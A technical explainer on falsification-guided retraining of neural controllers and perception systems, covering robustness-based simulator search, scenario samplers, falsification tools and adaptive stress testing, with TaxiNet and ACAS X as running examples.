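# Falsification-guided retraining of neural controllers and perception systems

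## The loop from failure search to retraining

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. In a vehicle, a perception network turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into an estimate of something the vehicle needs to know, such as the distance to an obstacle. A neural controller turns such estimates into an action, such as a steering angle. Falsification-guided retraining is a way to improve either network. Engineers search a simulator for conditions in which the vehicle as a whole fails, build training data from those failures, retrain the network, and search again.

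TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes one cycle of failure search and retraining on this system. The camera is on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the plane's distance left or right of the centreline and its angle to that line. A handwritten control program converts these two estimates into a steering angle, the plane moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. In a design with a neural controller, a second network would replace the handwritten program. The system under test consists of the camera, network, controller and aircraft.

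Recordings of ordinary taxiing would make poor training data for the situations that matter most. Pilots keep to the middle of the runway, so a recording holds thousands of nearly identical views from the centreline and almost none from six metres off it at a steep angle. Some failures also require an unusual combination of conditions, such as a clear sky and an afternoon sun that casts the plane's shadow into the image. Driving data has the same gap. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a driving policy copied from a human compounds its errors once it leaves the states the human visited, because a small mistake puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next mistake is larger. The recording also doesn't show the correct action in those states. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of driving software in scenes rebuilt from real logs, points out that when the software reaches a state the human never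 did, the log describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic.

### One pass through the loop

The loop begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, written as a formula that a program can check against a simulated run. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. If d(t) is the plane's distance from the centreline at time t, the formula is d(t) ≤ 1.5 m for every t in the run. For runs that start further out, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker version, which requires the plane to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in at most ten seconds and then stay there until the run ends.

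Both formulas specify the plane's path, not the network's output. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) explain why in *VERIFAI*, the paper that introduced the software used in the taxiing study. They argue that a formal specification of perception itself is extremely hard to write, and perhaps impossible. A distance such as 1.5 m is easy to state, but nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels make up a runway.

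The search takes as input the specification, a simulator that contains the system, and a list of conditions to vary, each with its range. One setting of those conditions is a scenario. Searching over conditions is far more manageable than searching over pixels. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) counts 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images at 1000 by 600 pixels, whereas the taxiing study varied six quantities: two for the plane's starting position and one each for its orientation, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The simulator runs each scenario, and a monitor scores the run with a robustness value. For the 1.5 m rule, this is the smallest margin during the run, so a plane that strays to 2.1 m scores −0.6. The search procedure, or falsifier, may pick scenarios at random or use earlier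 scores to choose the next one. It returns counterexamples, which are the scenarios in which the system violated its specification, each with a record of the run.

The next step is to group the counterexamples into failure modes, each with a common cause. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, use an error table with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature of the scene. For features with a natural order, such as brightness, they compute the direction in which most of the failures lie. For the others, such as car model, they look for recurring combinations. They might find that a detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. Such a pattern is only a hypothesis about the cause, but engineers can test it in a simulator. Fremont and colleagues, for example, suspected that a shadow was causing irregular performance in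 the afternoon. When they turned off shadow rendering, the irregularity disappeared.

Engineers use the failure modes to build labelled training data, which pairs each input with its correct output. For a perception network, the simulator supplies the labels, because it placed the plane and has the true distance from the centreline on record. Fremont and colleagues captured one image from each sampled scenario. Labelling is harder for a neural controller, because the record shows that the plane left the runway but not which steering angle would have kept it there. The action that caused the failure may also come well before it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that is already going too fast to brake in time when it nears the obstacle, so correcting the last action before the crash would teach the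 controller nothing useful.

Retraining on the new data changes the network's weights. The search then runs again on the retrained system, with the same specification. Replaying the old counterexamples shows only whether those scenarios now pass, while a fresh search can also find failures that the first search missed or that the retraining caused. Finding no failures does not by itself prove that none exist. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a verifier as a method that is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. A falsifier has no such guarantee but is usually much faster.

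### Component errors and system failures

A component error is a wrong output from one part of the system, such as a wrong position estimate. A system failure occurs when the whole system violates its specification. Either can occur without the other. If the network always places the taxiing plane 1 m too far right, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the plane settles 1 m left of the centreline. Every estimate is wrong, but the plane never breaks the 1.5 m rule. With a constant error of 2 m, it would break the rule on every run. If the estimates are perfect but the controller turns too gently, a plane that starts 8 m out might need fifteen seconds to return, which breaks the ten-second rule without any perception error.

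On the road, too, a detector that misses a nearby vehicle may cause a crash, while the same miss far away may be harmless, as *The missing link* (2021) observes. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) makes this point in criticizing research that looks for any input a network gets wrong, regardless of what the vehicle then does. System failures can also have causes other than perception errors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes random hardware failures as well as detector mistakes among the causes of a faulty proximity alert in an emergency braking system. The *VERIFAI* paper describes a case where a perception error did lead to a crash. A simulated car's network missed a row of traffic cones because an orange vehicle stood behind them, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle.

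The word "counterexample" has two meanings in this literature. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses it for a trajectory of the whole system that violates a safety property, while the data-augmentation work of Dreossi and colleagues uses it for a misclassified image. A claim that retraining "removed the counterexamples" can therefore refer to either safety violations or misclassifications.

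Researchers can separate the two levels by replacing the network inside the simulation. In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues did this for an emergency braking system that had to keep more than 5 m from an obstacle, using two hypothetical detectors, one always right and one always wrong. If the system fails even with the first, the fault lies elsewhere, and if it passes even with the second, the detector makes no difference. The method searches for misclassified images only in the remaining scenarios, then tests each one in the full simulation to see whether it leads to a violation. After their own search, Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the plane's true position, reran the counterexamples, and found that every run now satisfied the specification. If the runs had still failed, retraining the perception network could not have fixed them.

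An open-loop test measures component errors. It feeds the network a fixed sequence of recorded inputs and compares each output with the right answer, so a bad output doesn't change the next input. In a closed-loop test, outputs affect later inputs, so a steering error puts the car in the wrong place and changes its view. The two kinds of test only partly agree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published scores of eight driving systems on an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. The overall open-loop score ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop score (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be identical order), but the correlation for the open-loop collision measure was only 0.45. Neither figure is precise with so few systems. In *Lao Siji*, longer training on recorded data gave the lowest open-loop error among a family of variants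 but also added the most closed-loop failures for which the car was to blame. A fall in estimation error after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle has become safer.

### Three ways to retrain

Engineers can use counterexamples by building a new training set and training a network on it from scratch, which gives them full control over its proportions. In one experiment, Fremont and colleagues raised the share of images from a stretch of runway around an intersection from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 m of the runway from 20% to 35%, because the network had trouble in both places. They kept the size of the set fixed, and the share from the rest of the runway fell from 60% to 15%.

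Another way to retrain is to add the counterexamples to the old training set. Dreossi and colleagues generate images that the current model misclassifies, add them, train on the enlarged set, and repeat until accuracy is high enough. They contrast this with ordinary data augmentation, which rotates, crops or recolours existing images without regard to what the model has already learned. The old examples help preserve the old behaviour, but they also outnumber the new ones.

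Fine-tuning starts from the existing network's weights and continues training on new data. It usually takes the least compute of the options, so it suits a loop with many rounds. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which trains a controller together with a function meant to certify its safety, starts each round from the previous round's parameters. However, if the new data contains only counterexamples, the network can get worse at cases it previously handled well, because those cases are no longer in its training data.

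In practice these categories overlap, because the training data and the starting weights are chosen separately. Fremont and colleagues also fine-tuned an already retrained network for twenty more passes through its old training set, enlarged by 20% with new images. A reader has to check a study's methods section to know which combination of data and starting weights produced its results.

### The origin in program synthesis

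The loop derives from a more rigorous one, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which is a technique for writing programs automatically. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presents a tool that fills in holes that a programmer has left in a program. One component proposes values for the holes, and another searches for an input on which the completed program fails.

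*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives the example of finding the constant c for which x × c equals x + x for every x. If the tool starts with only the input x = 0, any constant works, so it might propose 5. The checker then returns x = 3 as a counterexample, because 3 × 5 is 15 but 3 + 3 is 6. The next candidate must work for both 0 and 3, which leaves only 2, and the checker finds no more counterexamples. Real problems are much bigger, but the number of rounds can stay small. For one encryption program, the tool found more than 1,024 constants after trying only 600 candidates. The method works because each new candidate is guaranteed to handle every counterexample collected so far.

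A neural network trained in the usual way comes with no such guarantee. Training lowers an average,

L(w) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λR(w),

where w stands for the weights, m for the number of training examples, ℓ for the error on one example, and λR(w) for a penalty that favours simpler solutions. One counterexample among 10,000 examples carries a ten-thousandth of the average. Training can lower L by doing slightly better on the other 9,999 and still get that one wrong. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, list this among the main differences between the two fields: synthesis looks for a program consistent with every example, whereas machine learning tolerates some misclassification.

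Even methods that aim to prove stability mathematically often train this way. *PolarNet* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a falsifier adds points to the training set and the learner minimises the average violation over them. But *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good starting network, the counterexamples are hard to eliminate and accumulate until training fails.

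The loop is also not guaranteed to terminate in general. The termination results from program synthesis cover finite sets of inputs, but a network's inputs are effectively infinite. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop terminates for linear models and single neurons if the checker always returns the worst violation. They also constructed a case with unbounded inputs where the loop never terminates. They left open whether it terminates for ordinary networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters in practice.

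One of their examples shows that the loop can run forever even if it fixes every counterexample perfectly. A model with a single parameter θ outputs θ − x, and the output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The smallest θ that satisfies this is 1. A checker that returns the worst violation, x = 1, leads to this value in one step. A checker that returns any violation might produce 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each time, θ rises just far enough to fix the latest counterexample, so it stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends. This was not a practical problem in their experiments, where checkers that stopped at the first violation usually led to a faster repair on the larger networks. But those experiments mostly used a repair method that enforces the counterexamples as constraints during training, so they are weak evidence that merely adding counterexamples to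 a data set works.

Kresse and colleagues replace retraining with a repair procedure that is guaranteed to stop, although it may stop without having found a repair. It works on controllers that divide the vehicle's possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each, and it changes the action only in the cells where it needs to. They can prove that it stops because there are finitely many cells and actions. They tested it on three control tasks in which the controller receives the vehicle's state directly instead of a camera image.

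## Searching a simulator for conditions that break the system

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance. A plane that strays 1.4 m from the centreline and a plane that never leaves it both pass Boeing's 1.5 m rule. Their robustness values, 0.1 and 1.5, show which plane came closer to failing, so a falsifier can next try scenarios similar to that one.

### Turning a requirement into a number

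Engineers usually write such requirements in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. A formula starts from simple comparisons and joins them with operators such as "and", "always" and "eventually". The robustness value, ρ, follows the structure of the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules:

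- For a comparison such as d(t) ≤ 1.5, ρ is the margin, 1.5 − d(t).
- "Not" reverses the sign of ρ.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in a time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a plane starts 4 m from the centreline, and the simulator records its distance every five seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
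|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Margin (m) | −2.5 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For "always within 1.5 m", ρ is the smallest margin in the table, −2.5, so the run violates the rule. The ten-second rule nests "always" inside "eventually", so at some moment in the first ten seconds the plane must be within 1.5 m and stay there. The smallest margin is −2.5 from 0 seconds onwards, −0.9 from 5 seconds onwards, and 0.3 from 10 seconds onwards. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, so ρ is 0.3 and the run passes. Starting later only removes readings, so the 10-second start always gives the largest value, and the rule is equivalent to "always within 1.5 m from 10 seconds onwards".

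If the plane had drifted to 1.9 m at 25 seconds, ρ would have been −0.4 for the ten-second rule but still −2.5 for the strict rule, because ρ depends only on the worst moment the rule covers, and for the strict rule that was the start. A search using the strict rule would get no information from this run about anything after the start.

Formulas that combine different units cause another difficulty. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 rpm. At a speed of 100 and 4,450 rpm, the margins are 20 and 300. The "and" rule returns the smaller margin, 20, so the result doesn't reflect the engine, which is proportionally much closer to its limit. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes a tool, ForeSee, that searches over the parts of the formula to avoid this scale problem.

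Once ρ is defined, falsification becomes a minimisation over scenarios s:

minimise ρ(φ, M(s)),

where φ is the specification and M(s) is the run that the simulator produces. Any s with a negative value is a counterexample. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A scenario consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at only the first three settings, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so ρ is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and ρ is about −0.2. The nested minimums and maximums give ρ sharp kinks and misleading local dips, so falsifiers mostly use search methods that need only its value, not its slope.

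### Scenarios instead of pixels

Semantic parameters describe a scene in terms a person might use, such as the hour, the weather or the position of a parked car. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes, and VerifAI is a toolkit for searching them.

A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, along with constraints that every scene must meet. The program for the taxiing study draws the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. With probability 2/3, it sets no rain and picks any of six cloud types. Otherwise, it sets the rain between 25% and 100% and picks only from cloud types compatible with rain. A search that varied rain and clouds independently would waste simulation runs on heavy rain from a clear sky.

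VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so the same search code works for aircraft and cars. But an ordinary Scenic program always draws from the same distribution, so earlier results can't influence later draws. Fremont and colleagues therefore added parameters whose values come from a separate sampler. For example, a program might draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution and use the sampler to set the distance between the cars.

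An attack on pixels adds a small pattern to an image to change the network's output. The resulting image may be one that no camera would record, and the pattern would make a vehicle fail only if it kept working as the view changed. A failure found by searching semantic parameters comes with a physical description, such as a clear sky at 3 pm, which engineers can recreate, vary and render thousands of times for training. However, the failure is only as realistic as the simulator and the chosen parameter ranges.

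In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked how well simulated failures carry over to a real car. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team then repeated selected cases on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and one of these ended in a collision. Of the safe cases, 93.3% stayed safe. More than a third of the simulated failures did not carry over, even though the simulator contained a detailed 3D copy of the track. Retraining on simulated failures will therefore probably put some effort into problems that the real vehicle doesn't have.

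### Choosing the next scenario

Uniform random sampling draws each scenario independently, with equal probability across the range. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under that distribution. But this method finds rare failures slowly. If 1% of scenarios fail, the probability that 100 runs find no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Random draws also leave clumps and gaps. A Halton sequence spreads its points evenly by writing each run number in base 2 and placing the digits in reverse order after the binary point. Run 1 gives 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Run 2 is 10 in binary and gives 0.01, or 1/4. Run 3 gives 3/4 and run 4 gives 1/8. On a scale from 6 am to 6 pm, these are noon, 9 am, 3 pm and 7:30 am, and later runs keep filling the gaps. A second parameter uses base 3, a third uses base 5, and each further parameter uses the next prime. Fremont and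 colleagues used this method to cover the whole day in few runs when they investigated the plane's shadow.

Unlike these two methods, Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far. It fits a statistical model that gives a predicted robustness μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for any untried scenario x. A common rule is to run the scenario with the smallest μ(x) − κσ(x), where a larger κ favours unexplored regions. With κ = 2, a scenario with predicted robustness 1.2 and uncertainty 0.6 scores 0, so it is chosen over one with predicted robustness 0.8 and uncertainty 0.1, which scores 0.6. Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators, but *Optimal Control-Based Falsification* warns that such methods scale poorly as the number of parameters grows.

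The cross-entropy method changes the sampling distribution itself. It draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the failures, and refits the distribution to make those failures more likely. Let p be the operating distribution and qₖ the sampling distribution in round k. After drawing x₁, …, xₙ from qₖ, the method chooses

qₖ₊₁ = argmax over q of Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[ρᵢ < 0] · log q(xᵢ), with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / qₖ(xᵢ).

The term 1[ρᵢ < 0] equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The importance weight wᵢ corrects for how much more or less often qₖ draws a scenario than p does. VerifAI's sampler divides each parameter's range into equal buckets, and for buckets the maximum has a simple form:

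qₖ₊₁(j) = (sum of wᵢ over failures in bucket j) / (sum of wᵢ over all failures).

When a batch has too few failures, the method can use the runs with the lowest robustness instead, such as the bottom tenth.

### Yield against diversity

Suppose a runway has four equally likely stretches, with failure rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 20%. Under uniform sampling, (1 + 1 + 1 + 20)/4 = 5.75% of runs fail. The fourth stretch produces 20/23 of the failures, so the first refit puts about 87% of runs there and 4.3% on each of the others. The share of runs that fail then rises to 0.87 × 20% + 0.13 × 1%, or about 17.5%.

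The second refit depends on the weights. Without them, the method counts the new failures as they come. The fourth stretch now fails 0.87 × 0.20 = 0.174 times per run and each other stretch only 0.0004 times, so the fourth stretch's share climbs to 99.3%. With weights, a failure on the fourth stretch counts for 0.25/0.87 = 0.29 and a failure elsewhere for 0.25/0.043 = 5.75, which brings the share back to 87%. The expected results are:

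| Sampler | Runs on fourth stretch | Yield | Failures per 1,000 runs, fourth stretch | Failures per 1,000 runs, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 5.75% | 50 | 7.5 |
| First refit | 87% | 17.5% | 174 | 1.3 |
| Second refit, unweighted | 99.3% | 19.9% | 199 | 0.07 |
| Second refit, weighted | 87% | 17.5% | 174 | 1.3 |

The unweighted refit raises yield by a little over two percentage points. But failures on the other three stretches then appear in the data only about once in 13,400 runs, even though those stretches account for 13% of failures in operation.

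Weights stop the sampler from collapsing, but they do not make the failures varied. Even when only 87% of runs are on the fourth stretch, it produces more than 99% of the failures, and a training set built directly from them would have the same imbalance. A batch of 1,000 runs also has about a 27% chance of containing no failure from the other three stretches. The refit would then set the probability of those stretches to zero, and the sampler would never choose them again. A simple safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of runs for uniform sampling. Engineers can also use the weights to estimate the operational failure rate from a skewed sample.

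Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, replaced the cross-entropy rule with one from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each bucket j gets the score

Qⱼ = μ̂ⱼ + √((2/Tⱼ) ln t),

where μ̂ⱼ is the share of runs in the bucket that failed, Tⱼ the number of runs there and t the total number of runs. The sampler picks the bucket with the highest score. On the example runway, suppose 700 of 1,000 runs went to the fourth stretch and 100 to each of the others. The fourth stretch scores 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34 and each of the others 0.01 + 0.37 = 0.38, so the next run goes to one of the less-tested stretches despite its low failure rate.

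The samplers were compared on seven driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with 30 minutes for each. The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy. Its counterexamples looked more varied than those from cross-entropy, but this is based on a plot of the sampled points rather than a measured score. In a harder test, a car had to stay 5 m away from each of five others at an intersection. The cross-entropy sampler found no failures when a scenario had to violate all five requirements to count as one. The bandit sampler, with the requirements ranked by priority and five simulations running in parallel, found scenarios that violated all five.

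The choice of sampler depends on what the retraining needs. Dreossi and colleagues recommend samplers that ignore feedback, such as Halton, for finding diverse examples, and samplers that use feedback for quickly producing many similar ones. Similar examples can help with a known weakness, such as failures at a runway intersection, but they reveal little about whether the system has other weaknesses. Among other search methods, adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and quality-diversity search keeps the best failure from each region of the scenario space.

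### Falsifiers for neural control systems

Neural controllers can make each simulation run slow. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, timed a falsifier on a simulated self-driving car and found that the controller's computation took 79% of the running time. Their tool, Synthify, searches with a faster approximation of the controller. For this car, the approximation is a single formula that sets the steering signal to 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272, where η is the heading angle and d is the distance from the centre of the road. When Synthify finds a violation, it reruns the simulation under the same conditions with the real network. If the real network stays safe, Synthify adjusts the formula to match it more closely.

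Synthify also splits a specification into its separate requirements and targets one at a time. It picks at random 90% of the time and otherwise takes the requirement with the lowest robustness so far, so that the search doesn't spend all its time on an easy requirement. Shi and colleagues compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsifier, on eight control systems. Synthify succeeded in all of its trials, while PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 54.5% and never succeeded on three of the systems. On the other five, Synthify took a mean of 2.6 seconds to find one violation, compared with 33.2 seconds for PSY-TaLiRo. Most of that gain comes from a platoon of four cars, where Synthify took 1 second and PSY-TaLiRo took 129. On the remaining four systems, Synthify was 2 to 5.5 times faster.

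Synthify found violations of 83.9% of the separate requirements, against 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo. When Shi and colleagues removed the step that chooses among requirements, the success rate stayed at 100% but coverage fell to 46%. The team left out seven systems that had never violated their specifications in earlier experiments, so the eight it tested were already known to fail. Synthify also saves time only on running the controller. Viswanadha and colleagues note that a run in a realistic driving simulator can take a minute or more, so a faster controller may help much less there.

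Other tools build a surrogate, a learned substitute for the system or for its robustness value that is faster to run. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate random scenarios and fit a decision tree that predicts ρ from the scenario. Each path down the tree is a list of conditions, such as "throttle above 60 and brake below 10", so a path that ends in a negative prediction describes a region where failures are likely. The tool then draws new scenarios at random from that region and, if it finds too few failures, refits the tree with the new results.

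This method falsified 33 of 37 test problems. For an F-16 collision-avoidance system, it needed 400 simulations to find one counterexample but only 500 to find 50. That is convenient for retraining, although counterexamples from the same region may be very similar. To find a single failure, it generally needed more simulations than rival tools, one of which broke the F-16 system after an average of 21. There is little evidence on neural networks, because only five of the 37 problems had one as the system under test. The method failed on two of those five and succeeded in only half its attempts on a third.

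*NExG*, an earlier tool for neural controllers by Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), used a different kind of learned model. Its network predicts how to move the starting state so that the vehicle's later state shifts by a chosen amount. The search moves the starting state step by step until the run enters an unsafe region. Goyal and colleagues evaluated this exploration method on 20 systems with neural controllers and reported that its falsification version needed far fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo, PSY-TaLiRo's MATLAB counterpart.

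Two tools from 2026 cut the number of simulations further on benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for falsifiers and related tools. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification* learns the system's equations of motion from recorded runs, rewrites them as explicit formulas, and computes the input that minimises ρ under those formulas. If the real system passes on that input, the run is added to the data the model learns from. The paper reports orders of magnitude fewer runs than optimisation methods that don't model the dynamics.

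Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead have a large language model propose each input. The prompt includes the names of the signals, the results so far, and the signal values at the moment that determined ρ. Their tool needed the fewest simulations on average for 14 of 21 specifications, and for six it usually found a counterexample on the first simulation. Before the first simulation, a numerical optimiser has no information to guide it, while a language model can infer from the word "throttle" how to make a car exceed a speed limit. The benchmarks are public, so the model may also have seen them in training. The competition counts simulations up to the first counterexample, so its results are a poor guide to how well a tool would find the many varied failures needed for retraining.

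## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas a search that minimises robustness looks for the most severe violation, however unlikely the conditions behind it. Adaptive stress testing also varies conditions during the run. At every time step it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement.

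Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem formally. Let sₜ be the state of the simulator at step t, xₜ the disturbance, p(xₜ | sₜ) the probability of that disturbance in that state, and E the set of failure states. For a run of n steps, the task is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ being in E.

Adaptive stress testing includes probability because a thorough search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash.

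Suppose a taxiing plane runs for five steps. At each step the air is calm with probability 0.9, a mild gust blows with probability 0.1, and a violent gust blows about once in a million steps. Three mild gusts in a row push the plane to 1.6 m from the centreline, and one violent gust pushes it to 4 m. Under Boeing's 1.5 m rule, the runs compare as follows:

| Run | Probability | Sum of log probabilities | Robustness |
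|---|---|---|---|
| Five calm steps | 0.59 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three mild gusts, two calm steps | 0.00081 | −7.1 | −0.1 |
| One violent gust, four calm steps | 0.00000066 | −14.2 | −2.5 |

Adaptive stress testing finds the mild gusts, which are over 1,200 times as likely as the violent gust found by minimising robustness. The mild gusts are therefore a better use of retraining effort.

### The environment as the learner

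A Markov decision process models a decision-maker who observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. In most driving research the decision-maker is the vehicle. In adaptive stress testing it is the environment. Its actions are the disturbances, and the vehicle is part of the world that reacts to them. Reinforcement learning, which improves a decision-maker by trial and error, can then search for the disturbances with the highest total reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as:

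- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from failing;
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

The sum of the log probabilities is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the most probable run has the highest sum. The distance d guides the search before it has found any failure. R_E has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for unlikely disturbances. In the gust example with R_E = 0, the calm run scores −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0, which is higher than both failures. With R_E = 100, the mild gusts score 92.9, the violent gust 85.8 and the calm run still −2.0. The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so once the search has found one, it looks only for more likely ones.

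Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, use an equivalent design that gives zero for a failure and a large penalty, −α − βf(s), for a run that ends without one, where f(s) is an optional distance measure. They point out that the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But this bound applies to single runs, and thousands of slightly less likely runs could together account for most of the system's failures, so the method doesn't give a failure rate.

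### Tree search and learned policies

Lee and colleagues tested compiled aircraft software that did not expose its internal state. Their search therefore chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so it can be used to identify a state and recreate it.

Their solver, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree whose branches are seeds. Each iteration starts at the root and repeats a choice at every state already in the tree. If the number of seeds tried there is below kN^α, where N is the number of visits to the state, it tries a new seed. With their settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a state with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest

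Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward collected after choosing that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the amount of exploration. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the bandit sampler. When the run reaches a state outside the tree, the solver adds the state, completes the run with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best run so far, which may have come from a random completion. With equal computing time on 100 aircraft encounters, tree search found more and more failures as the budget grew, while plain random simulation found none.

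A tree covers only one starting state. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) instead trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to choose the disturbances. Its inputs are the starting conditions and the previous disturbance. In their test, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a single network covers starting distances from 26 to 44 m and speeds from 8.3 to 14 m/s.

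Their reward replaces the log probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average, in units of its usual spread. One disturbance of four standard deviations then receives the same total penalty as four of one standard deviation each. Under a normal distribution, the four mild disturbances are about 400 times as likely, so the reward may not reflect the difference that the gust example illustrates.

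In other cases, there is no obvious way to assign probabilities. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a neural driving policy among cars that choose between actions such as braking and changing lanes. Because those choices depend on one another, its search dropped likelihood from the reward and instead rewarded states that a classifier, trained on human labels, rated as dangerous. In one of two traffic set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures rose from 21% to 32%. This kind of search finds dangerous driving but does not show which failures are common.

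### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's successor to TCAS, which large aircraft have long used. Both systems advise pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the search would work the same way on one because it treats the system being tested as a black box.

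For two-aircraft encounters, the starting positions came from a statistical model of US airspace that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advisory to follow. The pilots obeyed every advisory, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise. For three-aircraft encounters, the team placed the planes on a circle, all heading for its centre.

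The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were already likely to lead to a conflict and the search then optimised for failure, so these proportions are not failure rates. In about six million simulated encounters that Lincoln Laboratory ran without such a search, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.00017 with a later ACAS X prototype and 0.00022 with TCAS.

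Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand and describe four main patterns:

- The planes crossed in altitude before a pilot had reacted to the first advisory, so one plane began its climb from below the other.
- One plane turned quickly while the other descended quickly.
- A pilot flew against the advisory during the response delay and only then obeyed it.
- A plane in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed.

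Most failures had several causes. The three-aircraft search also exposed a fault in coordination. The planes exchange messages in pairs to settle which climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then all got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The probability density of one such run was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a run in which one plane was caught between two others. Engineers can use these densities to help rank failures, although they aren't probabilities.

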